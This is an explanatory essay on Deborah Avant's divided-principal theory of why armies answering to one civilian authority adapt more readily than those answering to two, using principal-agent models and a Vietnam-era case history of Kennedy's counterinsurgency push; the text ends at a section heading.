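# The Divided-Principal Theory of Military Responsiveness in the US and British Armies

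## What does the divided-principal theory claim?

The divided-principal theory is a political science explanation of why some armies change how they fight when elected leaders want them to, while others keep their existing methods. The American political scientist Deborah Avant developed it in the early 1990s, first in a 1993 article in *International Studies Quarterly* and then in a book. Its central claim is that an army answering to one civilian authority will adapt to that authority's goals more readily than an army answering to two authorities that voters elect separately. The theory uses Britain as its example of the first arrangement and the United States as its example of the second.

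Powerful states often fight far from home against much weaker enemies, and these wars can go badly when the army keeps using methods it prepared for a different enemy. In *Political Institutions and Military Change*, Avant (1994) compared three such wars: the Boer War of 1899–1902, which Britain fought against two settler republics in southern Africa; the Malayan Emergency of 1948–1960, Britain's campaign against communist guerrillas in what is now Malaysia; and the American war in Vietnam. In her account, the British Army adapted with relative ease in both of its wars, while the US Army in Vietnam was reluctant to change at all. Both countries were powerful and had elected governments and armies unlikely to seize power, so these factors could not explain the difference.

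Counterinsurgency puts an unusual strain on relations between politicians and soldiers. In *First War Syndrome*, a dissertation on how American and British forces fought insurgents, Austin Long (2010) describes it as two simultaneous jobs. The army has to defeat fighters who hide among civilians, and somebody has to build or repair a government for those civilians. Officers spend their careers preparing for something like the first job, but their education barely covers the second. So a government that decides it needs counterinsurgency is usually asking its army for work the army would not have chosen.

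### Principals, agents and doctrine

Avant drew on the new institutional economics, which studies how contracts, rules and incentives shape what people inside organisations do. Its basic relationship is between a principal, who delegates a task and is entitled to direct the work, and an agent, who carries it out.

Suppose a woman owns a restaurant and hires a head cook. She is the principal and he is the agent. He knows things she doesn't, such as how long a sauce takes and what the staff did while she was away, and he would rather make elaborate dinners than sandwiches. His recipes, his way of training new staff and the kitchen's habits correspond to an army's doctrine. Then an office block opens across the street, and the owner asks for quick, cheap lunches. Responsiveness is how far and how fast the kitchen changes to provide them. Now suppose the restaurant has two owners, who answer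 to different investors. One gives the daily orders, and the other controls the money and approves promotions. If one owner asks for sandwiches and the cook doesn't want to make them, he can appeal to the other.

The military version has the same difficulties. In *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, Jessica Blankshain (2020) notes that civilians and soldiers generally agree on the basic aim of a secure country but differ over how to achieve it. Soldiers also know more than civilians about war and about what they are doing. The delegation also has more than one layer. In her review of Avant's book for the *American Political Science Review*, the political scientist Kimberly Marten Zisk (1995) stressed that Avant treats officers as agents of politicians, who are themselves agents of the voters. She called the book pathbreaking because she knew of no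 earlier attempt to apply this approach to relations between governments and their armed forces.

People use the word "doctrine" for several things. The Strategy Bridge's *The Nature of Military Doctrine* (2017) describes it as the tangible form of a military's institutional beliefs. For Avant's question, doctrine has to include training and habit as well as manuals. An army can publish a new manual on guerrilla war and go on training for tank battles, and a researcher who read only the manual would record a change that never reached the field. Doctrine also has to stay separate from strategy, because a government may change what it wants from a war without its army changing how it fights.

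An army can be responsive to its government and still lose a war or act cruelly. The British Army adapted to guerrilla war in South Africa partly by burning farms and interning civilians in camps. The theory counts these measures as responsive to the extent that they served what ministers wanted.

Avant assumes that everyone involved, from elected representatives to generals, tries to protect or increase their own political power. Military leaders will therefore go along with civilian goals when they expect to gain by it, so it matters who can reward them and for what.

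### One civilian authority or two

In the United States, the president commands the armed forces, and Congress raises them, pays for them and writes the rules that govern them. Charles Stevenson's *Warriors and Politicians* (2006) traces this split to the founders' fear of standing armies. More than half of the 55 delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 had served in uniform during the Revolutionary War, so they knew that the country needed capable soldiers, but they also knew that Cromwell had used his army to seize power. The delegates gave Congress the power to create an army but forbade it to fund that army for more than two years at a time.

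Blankshain quotes a rough summary by the defence scholar Mackubin Owens of how the president and Congress divide control of the US military today. The president and the secretary of defense control the use of force, including strategy and the rules for opening fire. Congress directly controls the size, equipment and organisation of the forces, and indirectly influences doctrine and personnel. The Senate also confirms senior appointments, so a general's next job depends on both the president and Congress.

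The president and Congress are separate principals, in Avant's sense, because they are elected separately. The whole country chooses a president every four years, while House members face their own districts every two years and senators face their states every six. A president and a Congress can therefore want different things from the same army while both do what their voters elected them to do. Neither can dismiss the other over a disagreement about doctrine.

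Britain's formal arrangements are similar. Parliament votes the army's money, and since 1689 the Crown has needed Parliament's consent to keep a standing army in peacetime. But a British cabinet holds office only while the House of Commons supports it, and its ministers normally lead the majority party or coalition there, so one general election decides who controls both. A general who appeals to the Commons against the cabinet's orders is appealing to a majority led by the same ministers. In this literature, "parliamentary control" of the army therefore means control by the cabinet, and backbench members have little independent part in it.

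That is an idealisation, since ministers quarrel, backbenchers rebel, and some governments have little or no majority. Avant's theory requires only that such splits are harder for an army to exploit than the permanent division between a president and a Congress, because a cabinet that cannot hold its majority soon loses office.

### What Avant was correcting

Two books published in 1984 had framed the debate. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Barry Posen studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and compared two competing theories. Organisation theory treats an army as a large bureaucracy attached to its routines and independence. Balance-of-power theory focuses on foreign threats and how statesmen react to them. Posen asked, among other things, how well each country's doctrine fitted its political aims, the aspect of doctrine that matters most in the wars Avant studies.

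His answer, as Long summarises it, was that armies left to themselves follow preferences that all armies share, notably for the offensive. Civilians, who pay closer attention to the international balance, can counter those preferences by intervening with the help of officers who already want to disrupt established practice. Jack Snyder reached a similar view in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, his study of the war plans that led to the disasters of 1914. He argued that armies favour attack because it reduces uncertainty and brings them resources, autonomy and prestige, and that interests and beliefs harden over time into an ideology. He too thought civilian intervention could hold this in check.

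Armies have another reason to resist. In a later essay, which the Niskanen Center summarises, Posen argued that armies adopt doctrine to reduce uncertainty, and he listed intervention by civilian officials as one source of it. If he is right, a settled doctrine partly serves to protect an army from civilian officials who might want to change it.

Avant accepted most of this, including that armies tend to be parochial and that change often needs outside pressure. But Posen and Snyder said much more about why civilians intervene than about why intervention works. If intervention were enough, Vietnam would be hard to explain, since President Kennedy had pressed for counterinsurgency before the large American units arrived. Balance-of-power theory also gives limited guidance on peripheral wars. It predicts that civilians will intervene most forcefully when the country itself is in danger, which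 is almost by definition not the case in a peripheral war. Avant added the question of what civilians can do once they decide to act, and looked for the answer in the institutions they must act through.

Samuel Huntington, a founder of the academic study of civil-military relations, had already argued that the American separation of powers lets soldiers play civilians off against one another, and that Britain's more unified system makes control easier, as Michael Desch (1999) notes in *Civilian Control of the Military*. Desch saw the work of the 1990s as a revival of that argument in the language of principals and agents. This somewhat understates Avant's contribution, because she applied the general observation to a particular outcome, change in doctrine during war, and compared wars to see whether the outcome followed.

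Desch also objected that constitutions hardly change, so a theory built on them should predict a constant level of tension between soldiers and civilians, when the actual level rises and falls. This objection has little force against Avant's answer to her original question, because a constant difference between two countries could explain why their armies behaved differently. It has more force when people use the theory to explain why the US Army gave way to civilians in one decade and resisted them in another.

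That requires something that varies, and the usual candidate is how much the president and Congress disagree. Blankshain reports that Avant, in a separate study, linked open disagreement among civilians to more resistance from officers over their missions. Marie Harnly's *More Is Not Always Better* (2021) goes further and defines principals as unified when they agree on what the agent should do, how to monitor it and how to reward or punish it, and as divided when they don't. On that definition, the United States has unified principals whenever the White House and Congress agree. In Avant's comparison of countries, it always has divided principals, because the two branches are elected separately even when they agree. Her claim about Britain and America rests on this constitutional division, which makes disagreement more likely.

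### The research design

Avant uses a common design for small comparisons, choosing cases that are as similar as possible except in the suspected cause and checking whether the outcome differs too. In all three wars, a major power with an elected government faced irregular fighters far from home, with no risk to the homeland. The main intended difference was the structure of civilian authority.

Half a century separates the British wars in South Africa and Malaya, and in that time the weapons, the enemy, the governing party and nearly every serving officer had changed. If the army adapted both times, one gifted general or one forceful minister is a less likely explanation. Avant has no second American war to compare, but one chapter looks at the Central Intelligence Agency and the Marines in Vietnam, which served under the same president and Congress as the Army.

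That chapter matters more than its place in the book suggests, because the Constitution was the same for all three organisations and so cannot alone explain any differences in how they behaved in Vietnam. Avant's theory can explain such differences, because civilians set up each organisation separately, with its own budget process and path to promotion, and officers respond to the rewards their own organisation offers. This added detail also makes the theory harder to refute, since a determined reader can find some institutional peculiarity behind almost any difference once the outcome is known.

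The deeper weakness is that the comparison covers only two countries, so every other difference between Britain and the United States coincides with the difference in the number of principals. The British Army had generations of experience in colonial policing, while the American army that Avant describes was, in Zisk's paraphrase, wedded to ideas suited to a war in Europe. Comparing outcomes cannot separate the effects of such differences from the effect of the constitutional one. That requires evidence from inside each case about who pressed the army to change, whom the generals turned to, and what happened to officers who went along.

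### What would count against it

Long turned Avant's theory into a testable hypothesis. He reasoned that if civilians want counterinsurgency and govern through a unified system, the services should converge on what the civilians want. In a divided system, the services should diverge, and there should be signs that they used one branch of government against the other. He proposed looking for evidence mainly in testimony to the legislature and the legislature's internal papers. A major congressional inquiry attacking a president's push for counterinsurgency would strongly support the theory.

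Several findings would weaken the theory. One is a British army that resisted change even though the cabinet had clearly and persistently demanded it. Another is a US Army that changed promptly while the president and Congress were pressing it to do different things. A third is a US Army that resisted, as predicted, without any evidence that Congress played a part. The prediction would then be correct, but the explanation might still be wrong. Avant can partly answer this objection, because officers who know which requests they can safely neglect may never need to ask Congress for help. But a theory that relies too heavily on unspoken expectations becomes hard to check against the evidence, so supporters have to show at least that Congress gave the Army reason to expect protection. Cases in which civilians never seriously asked for change don't test the theory.

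Harnly gives an example from outside counterinsurgency that is awkward for the theory. In 2013 the US Air Force, short of money, proposed to retire all its A-10 ground-attack aircraft, expecting to save $4.2 billion by 2019. The Obama administration backed the plan. Thirty-three members of Congress, most of them with Air Force bases in their states or districts, wrote to the Pentagon to oppose it, and Congress then banned the retirement by law. The restrictions were still in force eight years later. The principals had divided and the Air Force had sided with one of them, as the theory would predict, but it ended up with less freedom than before.

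Harnly argues that the decision depended on money, which Congress controls by itself, so the Air Force's ally in the White House could not settle it. This narrows Avant's claim but doesn't refute it, because Avant wrote about how armies fight and never claimed that a divided government lets them win every argument over equipment. Having two masters gives an army freedom to act only where each has enough influence over the matter to weaken the other's demands. Wartime doctrine is plausibly such a case, because the president can order an army to fight differently, while Congress controls the budgets and confirmations that determine whether its officers are rewarded for doing so.

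## Why would an army obey two civilian masters less than one?

Avant argues that elections affect how armies fight by shaping officers' careers. She summarized the argument in an essay for *Civil-Military Relations and the Not-Quite Wars of the Present and Future* (1996), edited by Vincent Davis. Voters choose civilian leaders, who want to stay in office. Those leaders decide how to supervise the army, including what to check, what rules to write and whom to promote. Officers notice which colleagues get good postings and which parts of the army get money, infer what conduct will be rewarded, and train and fight accordingly. Avant treats an army's readiness to innovate as a matter of employment incentives.

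Expectations like these change slowly. A colonel with twenty years' service has learned which jobs lead to promotion to general, and one speech from a president is unlikely to persuade him that those jobs have changed. He will wait to see who appears on the next few promotion lists.

For voters to matter here, Avant need only assume that politicians avoid fights that could lose them support, which can be true even though few people vote on military doctrine. A public quarrel with a popular general is such a fight, and the support at risk depends partly on whether the general has somewhere to take his complaint.

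### Punishing afterwards or binding in advance

A government can control an army by rewarding or punishing officers after they act, or by binding them beforehand with rules and procedures. Avant argues that a unified principal can rely on the first method because it can punish officers without losing much electoral support. British officers know that a general whom the cabinet dismisses has nowhere to appeal, so they try to work out what the cabinet wants before it has to insist.

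If the restaurant has one owner, she can ask the cook for lunches that sell, without specifying the sandwiches, and check the takings after a month. The cook knows she can replace him, so he will probably find out what the office workers like. Two owners who distrust each other can't give him that freedom, because each worries that the other will defend him when the takings come in. So each writes down in advance what he must buy, cook and report. The cook is then safest following those rules, whether or not the lunches sell.

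An American president can dismiss a general too, but risks a bigger political fight. Harry Truman removed Douglas MacArthur from command in the Korean War in April 1951. Eight days later MacArthur addressed a joint meeting of Congress, and two Senate committees then spent weeks taking testimony about the dismissal. Truman had the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and MacArthur never returned to command. But a president who expects a fight like that will dismiss few generals, and probably won't dismiss one over how battalions train for village patrols.

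Divided principals therefore rely more on procedure. Congress can demand reports, attach conditions to spending or write into law who has to approve a decision, and the president's appointees can add requirements of their own. The political scientists Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell explained this difference in general terms in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government* (1994), which Avant cites. They argued that a country which chooses a presidential or a parliamentary system also chooses a type of bureaucracy, without quite meaning to. They compare each system to an organism with its own genetic code, in a passage quoted in the Brazilian research review *Resenha de estudos*.

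The argument starts from how hard it is to change a law. An American bill has to get past two chambers and the president, so a rule that becomes law is difficult to remove. Politicians who win a fight over an agency know that their opponents may control it in a few years, so they write detailed rules to bind it. In Britain, the next majority can repeal such rules with an ordinary vote. Detailed rules would give the winners little protection, and until the next election they would mostly get in the way of the ministers who wrote them.

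This is a handicap in an unexpected war, because legislators write rules for the wars they expect, and an army can follow every rule and still fail to adapt. Congress seldom legislates on doctrine, though, so the effect has to come indirectly, through budgets, equipment and promotions, which makes it slower and harder to trace than in the restaurant comparison.

After-the-fact control is also hard to observe when it works. Ministers dismiss nobody if officers correctly anticipate what they want, but the same happens if ministers pay no attention and the army already agrees with them. A historian can't tell these cases apart by counting dismissals. Better evidence would be letters or minutes in which officers attribute a change to what the cabinet would or would not accept.

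### Disagreement over goals and distrust over methods

Avant describes two ways that divided civilian control can make an army less responsive. In one, the branches disagree over goals, and the army is likely to side with whichever branch is closer to its own view. Her example is Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the federal government occupied the defeated South. Army leaders sided with Congress against President Andrew Johnson because they, like Congress, wanted a more active policy there. Johnson therefore had reason to think the army was unresponsive, even though Congress had reason to think it was responsive.

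The other route is distrust over methods of oversight, which Avant thinks is more common. The branches agree on what the army should do but not on how to supervise it, because a method that gives the president a clear view of the army may give Congress a worse one. If a secretary of defense moves all budget analysis into his own office, he can compare the services' plans, but committees that used to hear several competing estimates hear only his. Members of Congress may oppose his method while supporting his policy, and during the dispute officers have more room to interpret the policy for themselves. Avant gives the example of Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, whose methods many in Congress disliked although they broadly shared Kennedy's aims.

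Of the two, distrust over methods is much harder to test. Members of Congress complain about how secretaries of defense run the Pentagon almost every year, so a researcher who looks for distrust will find it. The evidence has to show that the distrust stopped a particular correction. Good evidence would be a committee protecting an officer whom the secretary was trying to remove, rather than just complaining about the secretary's statistics.

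From this reasoning, and from general theories of delegation, Avant predicts three patterns under divided control:

- **Costlier policy.** Civilians may get roughly what they want, but they pay too much or wait too long for it, and the army has more slack.
- **Playing civilians off against each other.** Officers look for support for what they already prefer, and military opinion carries more weight when civilians disagree.
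- **Caution.** Officers take small, well-defended steps and ask for clear criteria of success, so that nobody can blame them afterwards.

The prediction of caution is the most interesting of these because it doesn't depend on what the officers want. Suppose some civilians ask for plans to operate in dangerous places, others won't tolerate casualties, and still others are cutting the budget. If no plan can satisfy all of them, even a perfectly obedient general would write a timid one with many conditions. Avant used this argument to defend American generals whom critics accused of obstructing the interventions of the 1990s.

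Divided civilian control also makes disobedience harder to identify. The White House can't easily tell a general who delays because he dislikes a mission from one who delays because he fears a congressional hearing. Once the president and Congress agree, the fearful general should start to act because he no longer has a reason to wait, while the other will keep looking for excuses until someone makes him stop.

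### Positions on a line

Political scientists often represent disagreement over goals as positions on a line. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, credits Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott, among others, with pioneering such models for agencies with several principals. A simple version shows how an army can exploit a split between its civilian masters.

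In a hypothetical example, armies are placed on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is an army that prepares only for conventional battles and 100 is an army that prepares only for counterinsurgency. The president wants 70, Congress wants 20, and the army wants 10. Each prefers points closer to its own position. The army chooses first, and civilians can correct it only if both branches agree on the correction.

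The army can then choose any point from 20 to 70 without being overruled. If it chooses 40, the president wants a higher number and Congress wants a lower one, so they can't agree on a change. Below 20, both want a higher number, so they can agree. If the army stays at 10, Congress will accept anything up to 30, which is as far from 20 as 10 is, and the president will accept any increase. Since both prefer 20 to anything lower, their bargain will land at 20 or above. The army can't do better than 20, so it chooses 20 without waiting to be corrected. This gives Congress what it wants and leaves the army 50 points from what the president wants.

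The result changes with the positions:

| Civilian positions | Army's own preference | Army delivers |
|---|---|---|
| President 70, Congress 20 | 10 | 20 |
| One cabinet at 70 | 10 | 70 |
| President 70, Congress 70 | 10 | 70 |
| President 70, Congress 50 | 10 | 50 |
| President 70, Congress 20 | 40 | 40 |
| President 70, Congress 20 | 90 | 70 |

A president and a Congress that both want 70 get the same result as a cabinet that wants 70. In this example, the constitution matters only because separate elections make disagreement more likely. The army has no fixed loyalty to Congress, and it sides with the president if it wants more counterinsurgency than anyone else.

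The example's result depends on the assumption that a correction needs both branches. If the president could impose 70 alone, or Congress could impose 20 alone, the other branch's position would make no difference. Congress did in effect impose its position alone when it banned the retirement of the A-10. Doctrine falls somewhere between these cases because the branches share control of it. The example gives each branch a strict veto, which overstates how safe the army is from correction.

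The example also covers only disagreement over goals. When both branches want 70, the army delivers 70, however much the branches distrust each other's methods. So the example can't explain the situation Avant considers most common.

### When several principals offer rewards

In economics, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) studied common agency, in which several principals try to influence one agent. One of their examples is a brand manager who answers to both a marketing chief and a finance chief, each with some control over his pay. They call common agency "intrinsic" when the situation itself gives the agent several principals. An American general is in that position because he can't serve under the president without also being supervised by Congress. Bernheim and Whinston observed that principals in such cases could gain by cooperating.

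The economist Avinash Dixit worked out how much two masters lose by failing to cooperate, and his lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) contain a simple version that we can follow here. Civilians want some result, such as a district where guerrillas can no longer collect taxes, and they value each unit of it at *b*. An officer's effort produces the result. Civilians can't see his effort, and the result they measure depends partly on luck. They reward him at a rate *s* for each unit they measure. The reward could be money or, as Dixit notes, something like a letter of recommendation. For an officer it would usually be promotion.

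The best rate depends on how much the officer dislikes risk (*r*), how steeply the cost of effort rises as he works harder (*k*), and how noisy the measurement is (*v*). He works until a little more effort would cost him as much as it earns him, which makes his effort *s/k*. A higher rate therefore gets more work out of him. It also makes his career depend more on luck, and his principal has to compensate him for that or he will leave. A single principal who weighs these effects sets the rate at the value of the result minus a charge for risk:

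s = b − r·k·v·s, which gives s = b/(1 + r·k·v)

Now suppose *n* principals set their rewards independently. The officer responds to the combined rate *s*. Principal *i* values the result at *bᵢ*, and these values add up to *b*. Each principal takes the others' rates as given and chooses its own in the same way:

sᵢ = bᵢ − r·k·v·s

Adding up all *n* equations gives the combined rate:

s = b − n·r·k·v·s, which gives s = b/(1 + n·r·k·v)

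Principals who decide separately each subtract the whole charge for risk, while those who decide together subtract it only once. This is because any principal who separately raises the rate has to compensate the officer for the extra risk on top of everything he already has at stake. If r·k·v equals 1, adding a second principal lowers the combined rate from *b*/2 to *b*/3, and the officer's effort also falls by a third. With five principals, the rate would be *b*/6.

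Dixit reaches the same formula for two principals who care about different results, and he notes that *n* replaces the 2 when there are more. In his version, when r·k·v is 1, the principal who wants the result offers 2*b*/3, which is more than the two would offer if they acted together. The other principal sets a rate of −*b*/3 and so penalises the officer for succeeding. That principal does so because discouraging work on the result is a cheap way to reduce the fixed pay the officer needs, not because of any objection to the result. Dixit adds that the problem gets worse when the two tasks compete for the agent's effort, as tank exercises and village patrols compete for a battalion's time.

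The derivation works however the principals divide *b* among themselves, so rewards weaken even when all the principals want the same thing. The model therefore comes closer than the line does to Avant's distrust over methods. But in the model, rewards weaken because the principals fail to coordinate them, and distrust is only one possible reason for that failure.

A second principal lowers the rate by about 8 percent if r·k·v is 0.1, and by nearly half, the most possible, if it is 10. The rate doesn't fall at all if the officer doesn't mind risk or if civilians can measure the result perfectly. The effect is probably large in counterinsurgency, because a quiet district may mean that the guerrillas have lost or that they already run it.

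Other papers have similar results. *Common Agency and Coordination*, by Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, assumes complete information and proves that several principals can still bring about an efficient outcome if each one's offers honestly reflect what it values. *Reform for Sale*, by Lefebvre and Martimort (2023), studies lobbies that try to influence a policymaker whose effort they can't see, and finds that like-minded lobbies each leave it to the others to provide the incentive. So having several principals isn't enough to weaken control. They must also be unable to see what the agent does, and neither the White House nor a Senate committee can see much of what a company does on patrol.

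Dixit also identifies a remedy. If each principal could reward the agent only for the result it cares about, the combined rate would return to *b*/(1 + r·k·v). He doubts that politicians could keep to this arrangement, and it is hard to see how they would in military affairs, since the same officers and budget serve every purpose.

The model fits armies only loosely. The derivation requires the branches to negotiate a fixed salary with each officer, but Congress sets officers' pay by law. The model is also about how hard an agent works, while Avant wants to know what he works at, since nobody thinks American officers in Vietnam were idle. The formula is relevant to her question only if "effort" means effort at the new task, beyond what officers would do from habit, which reinterprets Dixit's model.

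### Who does the watching?

Rewards and punishments require information, and somebody has to pay to collect it. Gailmard examines two legislative principals, such as two committees, that oversee the same agency. Both value the agency's project, but only the agency knows how much it should cost. Each principal can pay for an audit that may reveal the true cost, and both learn whatever either one finds.

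Suppose an audit has a 50 percent chance of success, and a success is worth 10 to each of two principals. The first audit is worth 5 to each, or 10 in all. A second audit helps only if the first one fails, so it adds 2.5 for each, or 5 in all.

If an audit costs 6, neither principal will buy one, although one audit would be worth 10 to the pair. If it costs 4, one principal will buy an audit and the other will rely on it, although a second audit would be worth 5 to the pair. If it costs 2.45, each will buy one, as they would if they decided together. A single principal who received all the benefits would make the best joint choice at all three costs.

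Gailmard also found that better audits can leave the principals worse off. If the cost of an audit stays at 2.45 but its chance of success rises to 60 percent, a second audit is worth only 2.4 to the principal who conducts it, so one of the two stops auditing. The chance that either principal discovers the truth then falls from 75 percent to 60 percent, and their combined gain, after costs, falls from 10.1 to 9.55.

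Gailmard deliberately gave his principals no conflict over what the agent should do, and showed that dividing oversight can still weaken control. This supports Avant's view that a split can matter even when civilians share a goal. But his principals are parts of a legislature. A president has a large defence department to monitor the army, and has much less reason to wait for a committee to do it. Gailmard also allows for private benefits from oversight, such as the publicity a legislator gets from exposing waste. These give each overseer a reason to investigate even when others do, but they also steer attention toward subjects that make good headlines, such as overpriced aircraft parts, and away from subjects like infantry training schedules.

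Clinton et al. (2014) studied how much influence Congress has over American agencies when the president belongs to the opposing party. They found that when more committees oversee an agency, Congress has less influence over its policy relative to the president. If the same is true of the army, extra overseers inside Congress may increase the president's influence. In the example with the line, if oversight is spread across too many committees for Congress to defend its position at 20, the army is left to deal with a president at 70. The number of civilian overseers is therefore a poor measure of how free an army is, because it matters a great deal which branch they belong to.

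### Would a second overseer catch more?

Common sense suggests, contrary to Avant's conclusion, that an army would obey two civilian masters more than one, because two have more sources of information. An officer who hides something from the Pentagon may find that a sergeant has written to his senator about it, and an officer whose superiors are suppressing bad news can take it to Congress. A cabinet that controls both the army and the legislature may hear less, because fewer people outside it have the power to demand answers.

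*Armed Servants* (2003), by the political scientist Peter Feaver, offers a useful way to weigh this objection. It describes relations between civilians and soldiers as a game in which civilians decide how closely to watch, and soldiers decide whether to "work" or "shirk". Working means doing what civilians want, in the way they want it. Shirking includes exaggerating what an operation would cost, leaking to newspapers and carrying out orders slowly, and has little to do with laziness. Soldiers compare what they would gain by shirking with the chances that civilians will catch them and then punish them. Feaver argued that American officers shirked more after the Cold War, even though civilians still watched them closely, in part because the officers no longer expected much punishment.

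His basic model has a single civilian principal, but it can be extended to two. Suppose an officer loses 10 if punished. One overseer has a 50 percent chance of catching him and an 80 percent chance of punishing him once caught, so his expected loss is 4. Two overseers have a 75 percent chance of catching him, but if they often disagree and the chance of punishment once caught drops to 40 percent, his expected loss is only 3. An officer who stood to gain 3.5 by keeping to the old methods would therefore obey one overseer but not two. The second overseer would increase the expected loss only if the chance of punishment once caught stayed above about 53 percent.

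The objection is therefore right about detection, at least when the overseers don't leave the work to each other. Models of several lenders to one borrower even suggest that principals who coordinate their monitoring will watch more closely than a single merged principal would. But Avant's case rests mainly on punishment, where the objection is weaker. The objection is strongest for misconduct that both branches would immediately condemn, such as theft or a concealed massacre, and weakest for doctrine, where the army's choices are usually public and the dispute is over whether to make it change.

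A second overseer can also catch the first one's mistakes, a benefit Avant takes seriously in her essay in Davis's collection. Defenders of parliamentary government point out that it can respond quickly to events abroad, and defenders of divided government reply that it guards against bad decisions by civilians. The framers of the American Constitution worried more about bad decisions, and Avant thinks the slack in the American system comes with the protection they chose. An army that moves to 70 as soon as a cabinet asks will do so even when the cabinet is wrong. For Americans who want less slack, she recommends that the president and Congress agree on what the army is for. She thinks discouraging generals from giving cautious advice while the civilians above them still disagree would be useless and possibly harmful.

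## How did the US Army respond to civilian pressure in Vietnam?

Two weeks after taking office in January 1961, President Kennedy ordered Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara to look for ways to build up forces that could fight guerrillas (National Security Action Memorandum 2). Stevenson explains that Kennedy thought future wars would most likely be small ones between clients of the superpowers, or between friendly governments and communist insurgents. South Vietnam was already fighting such a war with the help of American advisers.

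The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, answered in less than two months. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, sent the White House a study on developing counter-guerrilla forces, with a covering *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to Clifton, March 31* (1961).

The initial funding was small. According to *Instruments of Statecraft*, a history of American guerrilla and counter-guerrilla programmes, Kennedy's order provided for $19 million and about 3,000 more men in the Army's Special Forces, who trained to work with foreign fighters. The money was less than 0.05 percent of the $41.8 billion defence request he inherited. In March he put more into weapons for limited and guerrilla wars. But during the Berlin crisis that summer, he asked for another $3 billion for defence and two more Army divisions. An officer who judged the president's priorities by his spending would have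 concluded that Europe still came first.

Kennedy tried to compensate with personal attention. He visited the Special Forces at Fort Bragg, and in November 1961 he called the Army's major commanders to the White House and ordered them to develop counterinsurgency skills. General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, assured him that any good soldier could handle guerrillas.

In January 1962, President Kennedy complained in a *Memorandum From President Kennedy to Secretary of Defense McNamara* that he was "not satisfied" with the Defense Department's counterinsurgency effort, and he singled out the Army. He wanted preparation for insurgency to be comparable in importance to preparation for conventional war, with changes to organisation, training, equipment and doctrine to match. He also asked for a general near the Army's chief of staff to take charge of the subject, and for a review of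 officers' education from the service academies to the National War College.

Kennedy clearly asked the Army to change, but it is less clear what he expected it to do in an actual war. *Managing Global Counterinsurgency* (2012) argues that senior officials under both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson understood counterinsurgency as indirect help to foreign governments, not American ground combat. If so, Kennedy was asking for good advisers and for officers who understood insurgency, and he had not told the Army how an American infantry division should behave in a Vietnamese province, because he did not plan to send one.

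### Who was supposed to enforce the order?

On 18 January 1962 Kennedy created the Special Group (Counter-Insurgency), a committee of senior officials that met every week, usually for well over two hours. Its chairman was Maxwell Taylor, a retired Army chief of staff whom Kennedy trusted more than the serving chiefs. The other members included Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, as well as the deputy secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the director of central intelligence.

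The president's staff had first argued over the idea, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. In December 1961 a task force reported that nobody senior had the authority to coordinate the agencies involved, and it proposed giving the job to an existing committee under Taylor. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, objected that this would downgrade the secretary of state. One of Taylor's aides suspected that Bundy also disliked letting a strong group take decisions away from his staff. Lemnitzer warned that it was wishful thinking to expect such busy men to give the work much time, and suggested a small permanent staff.

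Avant's theory doesn't account for this quarrel, since everyone in it worked for the same elected president. The quarrel delayed Kennedy by only about five weeks, but it shows that an army may gain latitude from disagreements among its civilian superiors without involving Congress.

### What the Army changed and what it rewarded

The Army changed a good deal on paper. It published a manual on operations against irregular forces in May 1961, added chapters on the subject to its main operations manual in February 1962, and issued two more counterinsurgency manuals in 1963. Within weeks of Kennedy's complaint, it chose Brigadier General William Rosson as the chief of staff's special assistant on the subject. In February the White House received an 82-page report on the Army's Cold War activities, and a Kennedy aide told the Army that the president had read all of it "with appreciation".

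Thomas Parrott, Taylor's assistant, listed further progress that March in a *Memorandum From Thomas A. Parrott to President Kennedy*. The school at Fort Bragg had grown, and its commander's post now carried a general's rank. Selected colonels were going to South Vietnam to learn from the war. A presidential order of 13 March required counterinsurgency training for junior, middle and senior officers. Parrott also wrote that steps were under way to make such training and aptitude count in promotions to general.

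For Avant, that last item matters most. It seems to have made little difference to most careers. According to one explanation Stevenson cites, the programme had limited success because the Army set up no special promotion path for Special Forces officers, and its promotion boards gave little credit for advising foreign troops compared with commanding Americans. A captain who spent a year with a Vietnamese battalion, as the president wanted, therefore took some risk with his own career.

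The careers of individual generals show a less consistent pattern. Rosson, who took the counterinsurgency job, eventually became a four-star general. Decker left after one two-year term, but his successor, Earle Wheeler, said publicly in November 1962 that the essence of the problem in Vietnam was military, and two years later he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Presidents chose Wheeler and the men around him. Wheeler was an odd choice if Kennedy and Johnson wanted to show officers that counterinsurgency was the way to reach the highest positions.

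Courtesy seems to have played a part even in the choice of a commander for Vietnam. When General Paul Harkins was under consideration, Bundy complained in a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that McNamara had no personal judgment of him. Bundy thought the Chiefs wanted a four-star general so that they could replace the current commander without embarrassment, and he pointed out that this left few candidates for an extraordinarily difficult job. Harkins got the command, although the president's staff had seen the problem in time to insist on someone else.

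Meanwhile, the Army was reorganising for the wars it expected. The *Memorandum from McNamara to President Kennedy, January 21*, sent in the same month as Kennedy's complaint, discussed a new structure for Army divisions that the Army's own chief of staff had proposed the previous April.

The Army could also change quickly when a secretary of defense pushed it. In April 1962 McNamara told the secretary of the Army that its plans for moving troops by air were too modest. He demanded new ideas, insisted that cautious staff officers not weaken them, and suggested sympathetic people for the review panel. The panel recommended a division with about 450 helicopters. The Army gave its aviators an attractive career path, and by the autumn of 1965 an airmobile division was fighting in Vietnam.

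The Army's different responses to helicopters and counterinsurgency support Avant's claim about incentives better than her claim about the Constitution. The difference is hard to explain by divided government alone, because the Army had the same president, Congress and secretary of defense in both cases, and McNamara was no more tactful about helicopters. But some Army officers had wanted more helicopters for years, and an airmobile division could be useful in a conventional war, so McNamara was backing one part of the Army against another. He and Kennedy had fewer allies among officers on counterinsurgency, and they never built a career path that would have created more.

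### McNamara and Congress

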